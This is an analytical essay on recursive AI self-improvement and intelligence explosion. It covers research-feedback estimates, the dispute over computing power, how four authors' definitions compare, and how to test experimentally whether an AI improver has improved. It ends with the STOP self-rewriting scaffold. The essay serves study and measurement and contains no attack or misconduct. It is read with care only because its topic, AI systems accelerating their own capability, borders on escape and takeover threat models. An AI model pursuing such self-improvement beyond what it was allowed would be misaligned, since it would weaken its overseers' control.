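Cunningham and colleagues study the feedback at AI companies today, where machines do only part of the research. In their model, better algorithms change how hard the next discovery is, and they also make AI systems more capable, so these systems contribute more to research. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of discovery by 0.3% through the first effect and 0.5% through the second. The total, 0.8, plays the same role as p, and because it is below 1, growth slows down unless somebody adds people or computers. If the second effect rose to 0.9%, the total would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate.

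To estimate the strength of the feedback, the economists multiply three numbers and check whether the product exceeds 1:

1. The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. They estimate that both have tripled each year, so the return is 1.
2. The second number is the increase in research effort that results from a more capable AI. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be.
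3. The third is the increase in capability that results from better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale, and put this number at about 6.5. On that estimate, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.

The product exceeds 1 only if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%. For a rough comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points that AI had gained since early 2025, this comes to about 9% a point, which they think is probably an overestimate. An increase of 15% a point would have made the engineers about ten times as productive over the same 16 points. They conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems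 to be getting stronger.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper lists several estimates of this rate for different parts of building a model. The table shows how each would change the threshold if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Required gain in research effort per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times (first stage of training, largest models) | 18% |
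| 3 times (first stage of training) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 13% |
| 10 times (whole process) | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9% a point would be enough for acceleration. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If more effort is producing the same progress, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. In a METR post that month, two of the paper's authors described the calibration as very loose and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

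The forecast by Eth and Davidson and the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues are compatible, because feedback that is too weak today could become strong enough as machines take over more of the research. If each point raises research effort by 9%, the 7 points from tripling algorithmic efficiency would raise it by only about 85%. Once machines do all the research, tripling the efficiency of AI could triple research effort.

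Any acceleration might also be short. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that depends on two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. If each uses half the computation, making one of them ten times as efficient reduces the total by 45%, but no improvement to that algorithm alone could reduce it by more than half. They call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, also assume that returns fall as software approaches its limits, so progress eventually slows. They still expect AI that can do all AI research to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. This initial increase in speed doesn't depend on whether progress accelerates afterwards.

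### The dispute over computing power

The main dispute is whether millions of machine researchers could make rapid progress without more computers. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Epoch estimated that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If every idea needs an experiment and the computers can run only 100 experiments a month, ten times as many researchers would mostly add to the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

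The historical estimates of r may therefore be too high for a world with fixed hardware. They come from years when computing power grew quickly, so researchers could make easy discoveries at each new scale. Eth and Davidson accept this point and lower their estimate of r because of it. But they also argue that with better algorithms, each experiment would need less computing power, so the same computers could run more of them. Machine researchers could also find mistakes before an experiment starts and stop the experiment as soon as the result is clear. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

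Whether recursive improvement becomes explosive depends heavily on how large useful experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, better algorithms will let them run more and more experiments on the same hardware, but if experiments have to grow along with the most advanced models, that gain may disappear.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for an answer in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, they found that computing power and researchers are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When they allowed for the growing size of the most advanced models and of the experiments on them, they found that the two are complements, so a shortage of either holds back progress. The same data can therefore support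 either side, depending on what one assumes about the size of experiments.

Time could be a bottleneck too, because training a large model can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use some of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight months. This is the same arithmetic as in Solomonoff's argument, and the limit likewise disappears if some part of the training can't be shortened. Companies would also have less of each gain left for making the models more capable.

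Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree because the evidence is weak, since earlier estimates relied on flawed data and models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster their work would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

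## Where do the four authors' definitions agree and conflict?

Later writers often group the four authors together. Sandberg names both Good and Yudkowsky as proponents of an intelligence explosion in which "smarter systems can improve themselves". That wording fits Yudkowsky's seed AI, but Good's machine mainly designs other machines. Yampolskiy opens a paper on self-improving software by quoting Good, although Good's ultraintelligent machine would not need to change its own software.

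The table compares the definitions. Yudkowsky's row uses his 2002 definition of seed AI. In 2006, he wrote that many of his opinions had changed since then.

| Author | What improves | Who improves it | Starting level | Changes itself or builds a successor | Must growth continue? | May humans take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The intelligence of machines | An ultraintelligent machine | Far above the cleverest human | Builds a successor, or enlarges itself if it refuses to | Good assumes it will | They build the first machine |
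| Yudkowsky | The AI's own design | Programmers at first, then the AI | Possibly far below human | Changes itself | No, the AI need only be designed for it | Yes, until the AI can continue alone |
| Chalmers | Intelligence, or another ability that amplifies itself | Each system's creator | Human, or in principle lower | Either | Yes, for enough generations to reach superintelligence | Yes, as first creators or with enhanced brains |
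| Yampolskiy | Software, including its ability to improve itself | The software, alone or with others | Unknown, perhaps human | Changes itself so much that the result is a different system | Yes, and the gains should grow | Yes, in the indirect kind, though he doubts that this is self-improvement |

All four accounts contain a loop in which the product of one round of improvement helps with the next, so a single gain, however large, would not satisfy any of them.

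The four authors define different kinds of thing. Good sets a level of ability, Yudkowsky describes a design, Chalmers states a relation between a system's ability and that of the best system it can create, and Yampolskiy picks out a kind of software. A system can therefore meet one definition and fail the others. For example, a series of chip-design programs, each able to create one 10% better than itself, would meet Chalmers' formal condition. But if none of them could hold a conversation, none would be ultraintelligent by Good's definition.

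One machine could also meet all four. The definitions conflict only where the authors give different answers to the same question.

### Where the process can start

The largest apparent disagreement in the table is about the starting level. Chalmers starts his series with people, but adds that in principle a system well below human level could start it if it could improve itself or design better systems. He doesn't think it's obvious that any such system exists.

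Yampolskiy guesses that the minimum intelligence needed to start recursive self-improvement is about human level, but he doesn't exclude a lower one. He also says human level might be too low, because people already have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and have failed to understand how it produces their intelligence. He mentions a more pessimistic view, that starting the process takes more than human ability, and calls this a kind of "Catch 22".

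The comparison with DNA is weak evidence about software, because a program can test a change to its code within minutes, while a person who changed a gene for intelligence would have to wait years for a child to grow up to see whether it worked.

Good's high threshold doesn't contradict the lower ones. He claimed that an ultraintelligent machine would be enough to cause an explosion, which leaves open whether a lesser machine could cause one. In his 1958 lecture, he had required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one. Yudkowsky, by contrast, was describing where a project could begin, long before its improvements could sustain themselves.

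### How much of the work people may do

Good expected that, until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in very close partnership. He recalled that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman had suggested in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". A chess player could already use one this way, with the machine supplying fast, accurate calculation and the player supplying imagination. Good thought that what such partnerships achieved by about 1980 would help attract money for further development.

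In Chalmers's account, people could take part in the explosion itself by enhancing their brains. Someone with an enhanced brain might find further enhancements that nobody else could, and so on. He counts a person as artificial for this purpose if they have a brain implant or if their thinking extends into sufficiently advanced technology. Taken literally, this means a scientist with enough technology around her could become the first AI+ before anyone had built an intelligent machine. But he expects biology to limit the speed of such minds, so enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best a first stage.

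This brings Chalmers and Yampolskiy closer than they appear in the table. Yampolskiy does not count today's AI research as self-improvement, because the scientists "remain unenhanced". He also expects teams of people and AI to have an advantage in enhancing biological intelligence. If such teams enhanced scientists who then built better AI, his objection would no longer apply.

### Five cases

Applying each definition to the same cases makes the differences easier to see. Yampolskiy classifies the virus and the genetic algorithm himself, but we inferred most of the other entries from the definitions.

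| Case | Good | Yudkowsky | Chalmers | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymorphic virus | Far too limited | No self-understanding | Its copies are no better than it is | Self-modification |
| Genetic algorithm | Far too limited | The improver stays fixed | A method that a creator might use | Weak self-improvement |
| Program that buys memory | Improves itself, but must already be ultraintelligent to qualify | Not a change of design | Depends on whether it can then create better systems | Not recursive |
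| Human research community | Not a machine | Weak self-improvement | Can be the first creator | Not self-improvement |
| Laboratory where AI writes code and people choose what to keep | A partnership before the explosion | Possibly an early seed AI | Qualifies if each system can create a sufficiently better one | Indirect recursive self-improvement, or none |

Nobody would count the virus as recursively self-improving. Each infection produces a successor with a new disguise, but the successor is no better at making copies than its parent. The new disguise replaces one that detection software may now recognize, so at best the virus evades detection as well as before.

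A genetic algorithm produces improvement, but the authors differ over whether that is enough. Yampolskiy places it on the middle level. Chalmers considers a similar case in a footnote on evolution, in which less intelligent systems give rise to more intelligent ones through reproduction, variation and natural selection. He calls this at most an indirect example of the process, because by "creation" he means something more direct. Elsewhere he lists artificial evolution among the methods people might use to produce AI, so a laboratory could use a genetic algorithm to take the first step in his series, but the laboratory would be the creator.

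The definitions differ in what they require of the improver, as the case of a research community shows. Yudkowsky calls the community's progress weak because its members' brains stay the same. Chalmers requires only that the community create one system better than itself, so fixed brains are no obstacle at the start. Under Good's 1962 definition, a community of specially bred geniuses could produce an "explosive" development in science without any machine improving.

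The laboratory is the hardest case because the AI writes all the code, but the improvement can depend on people choosing which version to keep. Suppose an AI writes 20 new versions of its own code, of which two are 10% better than the current version and 18 are 2% worse. Choosing one at random would make the AI 0.8% worse on average. If people can recognize the good versions and choose one, the AI becomes 10% better.

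A genetic algorithm divides the work in much the same way as the laboratory, except that a fixed formula does the choosing instead of people. Yet Yampolskiy readily calls the algorithm self-improving and hesitates to say the same of the laboratory. The best explanation is that the formula, unlike the people, is part of the system being improved.

Chalmers's definition also depends on what counts as the creator. If the creator is the whole laboratory, it has produced a system 10% better than its current one. If the creator is the AI alone, and it cannot tell the versions apart, its successor will on average be slightly worse, and the series never starts. The later definition of seed AI on LessWrong excludes the laboratory, whereas Yudkowsky's 2002 account allows it if the builders designed the AI to eventually take over the choosing.

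### Bought memory

The authors disagree most directly about a program that improves by getting more hardware. Good counted this as self-improvement for a machine that refused to be replaced. He also suggested that the first ultraintelligent machine might as well have a large conventional computer and a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval installation, since they would add little to the total cost. He was interested in what the machine could do with all its equipment, not in how much of that ability came from its design.

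Yampolskiy doesn't count purchases as recursive self-improvement. Suppose a program with 100 units of memory earns enough each month to buy 10% more. After two years it has about 985 units, but it hasn't changed how it earns or spends money. This may be substantial progress if we measure what the whole machine can do. The program's design hasn't improved, though, because the original program would perform just as well with 985 units.

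This example also shows why a growth condition can't replace the recursion requirement, since memory grows exponentially but no improver gets better.

Chalmers doesn't say whether buying more memory counts as self-improvement, but his definitions imply an answer. If the extra memory only makes the AI faster, the AI hasn't become more intelligent. If the memory lets it create a system that it couldn't otherwise have created in any amount of time, its capacity to create has increased. Yudkowsky's position changed with the question he was asking. His definition of seed AI concerns the AI's design, but in 2013, when he asked how fast an AI might grow, he counted access to more servers among the quick returns.

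Turchin's definition of recursion conflicts with Yampolskiy's. Turchin calls self-improvement recursive when an agent improves itself several times and uses the earlier results in the later improvements. An increase in the ability to improve, which he calls "meta-improvement", is only a special case. A program that bought memory and used it to run a longer search for better code would therefore be recursively self-improving by his definition, even if its search method never changed. Yampolskiy's definition separates an increase in the ability to improve from an increase in resources, so it is more useful for deciding whether the improver itself has improved. But added resources may matter just as much as a better improver for predicting what a system will be able to do next year.

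### Do the terms form a ladder?

Self-improvement, recursive self-improvement and explosion form a sequence in which each term includes the ones before it. Self-modification is not part of this sequence because none of the other three terms requires it, though Yampolskiy's three levels encourage reading all four as a single progression.

Good and Chalmers both describe intelligence explosions without self-modification. Suppose people build a machine that designs a better one from scratch, on new hardware, and then keeps running unchanged. Each successor does the same. After 50 generations, the latest machine may be far beyond human ability, though no machine in the line has modified itself.

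If the whole line of machines counted as one system that modifies itself by adding machines, almost any technology would count as self-modification. The people who built the first machine would have modified themselves by building it, and so would a town that builds a library.

The three remaining terms also depend on the boundary, because they form a nested series only if a successor counts as a continuation of the system that built it. If each of the 50 machines is a separate system, none of them has improved itself, and Good's explosion is not self-improvement. Neither Good nor Chalmers needs to settle this, because their arguments concern how intelligent the latest machine is, whatever its relation to the first.

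None of the definitions supports reading the ladder as a route on which a system reaches each stage by way of the one before. People could build Good's first machine as an ultraintelligent designer, without any earlier period in which it improved itself. Reaching one stage also doesn't guarantee reaching the next. Hall pointed out that a mind able to create its equal may still be unable to improve without limit.

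### Sorting by the part that changes

Turchin instead classifies self-improvement by which part of the system changes. His main levels are hardware, learning, code and goals, which he divides into about 30 sublevels. He also discusses organizations in which people and AI improve software together, as well as increases in the number of AIs, so his scheme covers the laboratory, which Yampolskiy has great difficulty classifying.

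These levels do not correspond to the four terms. A change at any level may improve only how well a system performs its task, or it may also help the system make later improvements. The file sorter could make both kinds of change at each level.

| Level | Improves only the sorting | Also helps later improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A faster disk for the files | A processor it designed, which helps it design the next |
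| Learning | A catalogue of files already seen | A record of which kinds of changes have worked |
| Code | A quicker sorting routine | A better search routine |
| Goals | A subgoal of sorting the largest folders first | A subgoal of testing new search routines every Sunday |

The table uses subgoals because a change to the final goal is harder to classify. Turchin defines improvement as getting better at reaching a goal. If the file sorter stops trying to be fast and starts trying to make no mistakes, it may do worse by its old goal and better by its new one, so whether it has improved depends on which goal we use to judge it. None of the four definitions has a separate category for this kind of change.

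Turchin's scheme also leads him to conclude that an AI could reach a mild form of superintelligence, comparable to the combined intelligence of humanity, without any recursive self-improvement, a possibility the ladder would obscure. He expects returns at each level to diminish but thinks gains at different levels could multiply. If each of 30 sublevels brought a single gain of 26%, the total gain would be about a thousandfold.

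The gains multiply only if they don't depend on the same bottleneck. Suppose the file sorter spends 30 seconds of every minute calculating and 30 seconds waiting for the disk. A processor twice as fast and code twice as efficient would together cut the calculation to 7.5 seconds, but the disk would still take 30. The job would take 37.5 seconds instead of 60, making the sorter 1.6 times as fast rather than four times. Turchin's estimate therefore depends on how independent the 30 sublevels are, and he calls his figure for the combined gain very approximate. But he doesn't need exact numbers to show that a system could become far more capable without getting any better at improving itself.

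## Which definitions can be turned into tests?

The four authors' definitions also differ in whether anyone could verify that a system meets them. The table, which includes Mahoney's formal definition, shows what would count for and against each claim, and what no amount of observation could settle.

| Claim | Counts for it | Counts against it | Stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: the machine far surpasses everyone at all intellectual activities | It beats the best people at a random sample of activities | One activity at which a person does as well | The activities nobody tried |
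| Good: science develops explosively | Progress far faster than any past rate | Progress within the past range | Nothing, once people agree on a measure and a margin |
| Yudkowsky: the system is a seed AI | The builders' plans, and tests of its separate abilities | A design without this purpose | Whether the design will ever work |
| Chalmers: better systems can create proportionately better ones | Better systems produce better successors in trials | A proof that nothing better is possible | The best system that each could have created |
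| Yampolskiy: returns never diminish | Gains that hold steady or grow | Gains that shrink during the run | All later generations |
| Mahoney: the improving sequence is infinite | A proof from the program's code | A program that stops without producing a successor | Whether a sequence that is still running will end |

A single defeat would show that a machine isn't ultraintelligent, but victories can't prove that it is, because nobody has a complete list of intellectual activities. If researchers agreed on a list and the machine won at all 300 activities picked from it at random, they could be fairly confident that it surpasses people at more than 99% of the list, since a machine that could win at only 99% would have about a 5% chance of winning all 300. They still couldn't conclude that it surpasses people at "all" of them, and they would have to decide how large a margin counts as "far".

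Good's condition about the speed of science is easier to test. Suppose the fastest science on record once doubled its yearly output of confirmed results in five years, and people agree in advance that "far faster" means ten times as fast. A science that doubled its output in six months would qualify. Output is hard to measure, though, because machines could write thousands of trivial papers and somebody would have to judge which results matter. Good's prediction that an explosion would follow the first ultraintelligent machine is harder to refute, because he set no deadline and a defender could still say after ten years that the explosion was coming.

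Yudkowsky's definition describes what a system is designed to do, so a test can measure only the abilities the design is supposed to produce. To test self-understanding, researchers could ask an AI how far its score would fall without a certain component, then switch that component off and check the prediction. To test self-modification, they could choose a part of its code and ask it for a working change to that part. An AI might fail both tests and still be an early seed AI, since Yudkowsky expected the programmers to do most of the work at first.

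Yampolskiy's requirement that returns never diminish covers generations that haven't happened yet, so observed gains can't confirm it. Shrinking gains can't conclusively refute it either, because the system might replace its whole algorithm in the next generation and start to gain faster. A claim that gains on a stated measure won't shrink over the next 20 generations would be testable. Mahoney's infinite sequence also includes generations that haven't happened yet. His counter program is short enough that anyone can read the code and prove it never stops improving, but nobody has such a proof for a system that learns from files or experiments.

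### From a maximum to a budget

Chalmers defined G′ as the highest value of an ability among the systems that a given system could create. Trials show only what it did create, so they put a lower bound on G′. Lower bounds for two systems don't limit the ratio between their G′ values in either direction. Suppose an early system's best creation scores 110 after 50 attempts, and a later system's best scores 121. The measured ratio is 1.1, as the proportionality thesis might require. But if the early system could have reached 118 with a better plan, the true ratio might be only 1.03, and if the later one could have reached 140, it might be 1.27.

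A system that creates nothing better may also have had the ability but lacked the motivation or the resources. Chalmers calls such causes defeaters, but he concedes in a footnote that the line is "blurry" and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side of it.

The question becomes answerable if we measure what a system actually creates from a given starting point within a fixed budget. *Hyperagents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that modify other agents, uses such a measure, called imp@k. It is the largest gain a fixed modifying agent achieves when it generates up to k new versions of a starting agent. As *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the experimenters picked the best version on one set of tasks and measured it on another, so a lucky score on the first set couldn't inflate the result.

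Recording the best of k versions favours an erratic improver. If each version from one improver scores 30 or 60 with equal probability, ten attempts will almost certainly include a 60. An improver that always produces 50 has a better average but never reaches 60. The best score is the right measure if someone can test every version and keep the winner, but the average matters more if they have to use whichever version they get.

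### Building the comparison

Whether an improver has become better is a question that a finite experiment can answer, because it concerns two existing improvers and a limited budget. The improver comparison has several names. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call it a swap test, and Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran a version that they call an ignition test. It has six steps:

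1. Save a copy of the early improver and a copy of the late one, and freeze both so that neither changes during the test.
2. Give each an identical copy of the same starting system.
3. Give each the same underlying model and the same budget.
4. Set aside held-out tasks, which neither improver has seen and nobody has used to choose between versions.
5. Let each improver produce a successor, and repeat the whole process several times from the beginning.
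6. Score all the successors on the held-out tasks and compare the averages.

Improvers have to be compared on identical starting systems, because two systems with the same score can differ in how easy they are to improve. Chen and colleagues give the example of systems A and B, which both score zero, but any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. An early improver that worked on A and a late one that worked on B would appear to differ by 0.7, though they are equally good.

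The comparison can also be spoiled if the late improver has worked on the early system before and kept notes on which changes helped, because it could make the same changes again. Chen and colleagues did not count one published comparison because of a similar problem, in which the later system inherited notes that included parts of solutions to the new tasks. Using a starting system that is new to both improvers avoids this.

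Both improvers should run on the same model, because otherwise the test might credit the improvement loop with gains from a better model that the developers bought. But if the loop trained the new model, that model is part of the late improver and belongs in the test.

The budget can be an amount of money, computation, time or text processed by the model, and two improvers given equal amounts of one may use different amounts of the others. Two improvers that each propose 100 changes may also spend very different sums on testing them. Srikanth and colleagues built AIDE² to rewrite the code of an AI research agent. They gave every version of the agent the same number of dollars for each task, to cover both its use of the model and the cost of running its solutions. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* recommends reporting the gain at several levels of spending, which would show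 whether a different improver does better as the budget grows.

Experimenters also have to decide what information the improvers share. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes one test in which both learn from the same recorded experience and another in which each collects its own within the same limits. If both of the file sorter's search routines received the same 200 timings, the test would show which made better use of them. But Wednesday's routine is better because it chooses its trials well, so this test could miss the improvement. Letting each routine choose its own 200 trials would reveal it.

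Held-out tasks are necessary because choosing the best of many noisy scores produces an apparent gain even when nothing has improved. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 200 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 5 tasks from one test to the next. An improver proposes 99 changes, none of which has any effect, and keeps each version that beats the highest score so far. By a formula that Chen and colleagues derive, it will keep about four of these changes on average, and the last version kept will score about 52 or 53, although the agent will still solve an average of 40 out of 200 new tasks.

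New tasks don't help if the final grader has the same bias as the grader that guided the improver. Suppose the improver is guided by a language model that gives longer answers higher scores, and it gains 10 points merely by lengthening its answers. If the final grader's bias is 60% as strong, the final result will be 6 points too high. Chen and colleagues warn that graders from different model families can share a bias, so using a grader from another family isn't a sufficient safeguard. Where a task allows it, running the code or checking the answer against a known solution is safer.

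### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent solves 40 of 200 held-out tasks. An early improver and a late improver each produce successors from it, and the early improver's successors solve 46 on average.

The late improver's successors solve 47 tasks in one version of the experiment and 58 in another. In both versions, both improvers make the agent better. If the early improver's successors had solved 30 tasks and the late improver's 38, the late improver would still be better than the early one, but both would have made the agent worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* therefore requires the late improver to produce a positive gain as well as outperform the early one.

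The more the results vary from run to run, the weaker the evidence they provide. If each improver runs six times and the successors' scores have a standard deviation of 6 tasks between runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean scores extends about 7.7 tasks either way.

| Average successors | Difference | 95% interval | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 and 47 | 1 | −6.7 to 8.7 | Neither a better improver nor an unchanged one |
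| 46 and 58 | 12 | 4.3 to 19.7 | A better improver, from this start and with this budget |

Averages of 46 and 47 don't show that the improver stayed the same, because the late improver might be 8 tasks better or 6 tasks worse. Narrowing this range to 3 tasks either way would take a little over 30 runs of each improver. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one task would require about 565 runs of each, while six runs of each would detect a true difference of 12 tasks nearly 90% of the time.

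With three runs of each, a difference of 12 tasks would not be enough, because the interval would extend 13.6 tasks in either direction. Srikanth and colleagues used three runs for each improver and reported their comparison as inconclusive. They explained that noise builds up across both levels of their system and that more runs would have cost too much.

Testing a single successor repeatedly takes fewer resources than running the improver again, but it doesn't replace new runs. If the late improver happened to produce one excellent agent, 50 tests would measure precisely how good that agent was, but they wouldn't show what the improver would produce next time.

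A convincing difference of 12 tasks would establish recursive self-improvement for one pair of improvers and one starting agent. Other starting agents might give a different result, so a general claim requires testing several. The difference also wouldn't show that the improver will keep getting better. Chen and colleagues use "compounding" for the separate claim that the improver's gains grow over time, and testing it takes a series of comparisons. If successive generations of improver beat their predecessors by 4, 6 and then 9 tasks, all from the same starting agent, that would be evidence of compounding over those generations.

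### Why shrinking gains don't show a static improver

Published records of self-improving systems usually give the score after each generation. Suppose the agent in the example went from solving 40 tasks to 46 in an early generation, and from 150 to 155 in a late one. The late generation started with only 50 tasks unsolved, and they were probably the hardest, so the drop in gain from 6 to 5 doesn't necessarily mean that the improver became slightly worse or stayed about the same.

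To separate the improver from the room left for improvement, researchers can test both improvers on both systems. The record supplies only the early improver's work on the early system and the late improver's work on the late one. The other two combinations need new runs. They might give these results:

| | Early system, solves 40 | Late system, solves 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Early improver | 46 (gain of 6) | 151 (gain of 1) |
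| Late improver | 58 (gain of 18) | 155 (gain of 5) |

In both columns, the late improver does better than the early one. The late system is also harder for both improvers, as the rows show. The improver got much better, but the task got harder by slightly more, so the recorded gain fell.

The same record could have come from an improver that never changed. In that case, both improvers would gain 6 tasks from the early system and 5 from the late one. Chen and colleagues prove that if the state of the system completely determines which improver works on it, no amount of data from ordinary runs can distinguish these explanations. Running the same loop a hundred times would measure the gains of 6 and 5 more precisely but leave the other two boxes of the table empty.

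The opposite mistake is to take growing gains as evidence that the improver has improved. A fixed improver's gains will also grow if it reaches a design that happens to be easy to improve.

A harder set of tests would remove only part of the difficulty. If the late system scores 150 out of 200 because the test is running out of tasks, adding 1,000 harder tasks gives it room to improve. But better designs may also be harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this "frontier hardness", a fall in how productive direct improvement is as capability advances. Its model separates this from the recursive gain, the boost that better AI gives to later research. A longer test would not reduce frontier hardness, so researchers would still need to try both improvers on the same system.

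The late system is the more relevant starting point for predicting the next generation, because the improver will have to work on that system. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a comparison in which one improver first produces an improved system, and then the original improver and an updated one each work on that system with equal budgets. But the smaller gains at this stage make differences harder to detect. In the example, the late improver's advantage is 12 tasks on the early system and only 4 on the late one. With the same variation between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a 4-task difference would take about 35 runs of each improver.

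This design assumes that an improver can work on a system other than its own. That is easy to arrange when the improver is a separate module. If an agent edits its own code, researchers can have a copy of the late agent edit the early agent's code. If both abilities are in the parameters of one model, researchers could have the late model plan and run further training on a copy of the early model. That would take far more resources but follow the same logic.

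### How recent criteria differ

Several papers from 2026 propose criteria that don't require this experiment. They mostly ask whether the improver has changed. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) represents improvement as

A′ = I(A, D, B),

where the improvement process I turns agent A into A′, using experience D and a budget B. The process is recursive when accepted changes alter I, or the range of changes it can search, so that different candidates become likely in future. This rules out an agent that keeps applying one fixed prompt asking it to reflect on its work. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* similarly looks for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates.

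*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) lists four conditions for what it calls recursive self-design. They include that people or software can inspect and modify the target system, that an AI-driven process proposes the changes, and that later rounds can start from the versions it keeps.

An auditor could check such criteria by reading code and logs, without repeated runs. But an improver could meet them and still get worse. If the file sorter rewrote its search routine to propose only settings that crash the program, the range of future candidates would change. These criteria are useful for finding systems in which recursive improvement is possible, and the improver comparison can then show whether it has happened.

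*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) requires evidence of performance. It proposes tracking an agent's results on held-out tasks over many iterations, within a total budget, to see whether benefits last and build on one another. This is better than a single final score, but like any ordinary record, it can't separate the improver's effect from the system's, because the two change together.

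Another common test is to run the loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with it frozen. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* recommends this test to distinguish a better search procedure from additional search. Chen and colleagues accept it only as supporting evidence. Suppose the run with a changing improver ends with a system that solves 90 tasks, and the frozen run ends with one that solves 70. Letting the improver change was worthwhile over the whole run. But an early change to the improver may have led to a design with plenty of room for improvement, after which the original improver would have done just as well. To find out whether the final improver is better than the original, researchers still have to start both from the same system.

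Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. They distinguish what a robot does, how it learns, and the improver that revises how it learns. For them, recursion requires both that what the system keeps from earlier improvements makes its next revision of the learning procedure better, and that the improver, once improved, helps to produce its own next improvement. They propose a two-round experiment to test this, since a single round could show only that the improver had become better.

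By Luo and colleagues' standard, the file sorter has only improved its learning procedure, because the part that rewrites its search routine is no better than before. Comparing the old and new search routines would still show recursive self-improvement at the level of the routines. Anyone reporting a positive result therefore needs to say which component they tested as the improver.

### Choosing a scale for explosive growth

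A percentage score can show that one improver is better than another, but it can't show sustained explosive growth. An agent that solves 20% of its tasks can double its score only twice, and its gains must shrink as it approaches 100%. A small test also can't distinguish between very good systems. On a test of 200 tasks, a system that fails one task in 1,000 has an 82% chance of getting the same perfect score as a system that never fails.

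The next table compares four hypothetical versions of an agent on different scales. Task length is how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks the agent usually completes. The cost column shows how much each version spends to improve the same starting agent until it solves 100 tasks.

| Version | Tasks solved | Task length | Cost to reach 100 tasks | Weeks since last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
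| 1 | 20% | 1 hour | $8,000 | |
| 2 | 55% | 2 hours | $4,000 | 12 |
| 3 | 82% | 4 hours | $2,000 | 9 |
| 4 | 95% | 8 hours | $1,000 | 7 |

Improvement is slowing when measured by the share of tasks solved, which rose by 35, 27 and then 13 percentage points. But task length doubles every generation, and the generations are getting shorter, so each doubling takes less time. That would meet the condition of a rising growth rate, at least for these 28 weeks.

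Cost measures the improver most directly of the three alternatives to a percentage, because every version starts from the same agent and has the same target. It can halve many times, although it can't fall below the price of a single attempt. Computing prices also fall for reasons unrelated to the agent, so researchers should use fixed prices or count the computation itself. The choice of target also affects which improver looks better, since one might reach 50 tasks for $100 and then get stuck, while another needs $500 to reach 50 but goes on to 80. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* warns against confusing the cost of reaching a target with the final score for a fixed budget, because the two can favour different improvers.

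If "explosive" means fast or accelerating, a test has to record how long each generation takes, which the other columns don't show. But a company can shorten a generation by renting more computers. If the fourth version took seven weeks instead of nine because it had twice the hardware, the shorter time wouldn't be evidence that the system had become better at improving itself. The times can be compared fairly only if the hardware stays constant or the amount each version used is recorded separately.

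Task length has no fixed maximum, and its ratios are meaningful because eight hours is twice as long as four. In practice, a test can't measure beyond its longest task, and longer tasks are expensive to prepare because somebody has to time experts on them. Two tasks that each take a person eight hours, such as routine copying and a difficult proof, may not be equally hard for a machine. Task length also describes what an agent can do, so it can double because people improved the agent, even if the agent is no better at improving others.

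*Against the singularity hypothesis* requires anyone who predicts a singularity to name the quantity that will grow. To make the prediction testable, they should name it before the run starts. Otherwise, a supporter could pick the task lengths from this table afterwards, and a sceptic could pick the percentages. They also need more than four versions. If chance can make a generation two or three weeks longer or shorter, intervals of 12, 9 and 7 weeks are weak evidence that the generations are speeding up.

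## What have tests on real systems shown?

In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues let a program rewrite itself using a language model, then tested whether the new version was better at improving other programs. They called the method the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. Few researchers have since compared earlier and later versions of such a program so directly.

### A scaffold that rewrites itself

STOP's improver is a scaffold, a short program that organizes calls to a language model. It takes a piece of code and a scoring function, prompts the model for better versions of the code, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers applied this seed improver to its own source code and scored each new improver by the average quality of its solutions to practice tasks. The improver produced in one round then rewrote itself in the next, while the language model stayed the same.

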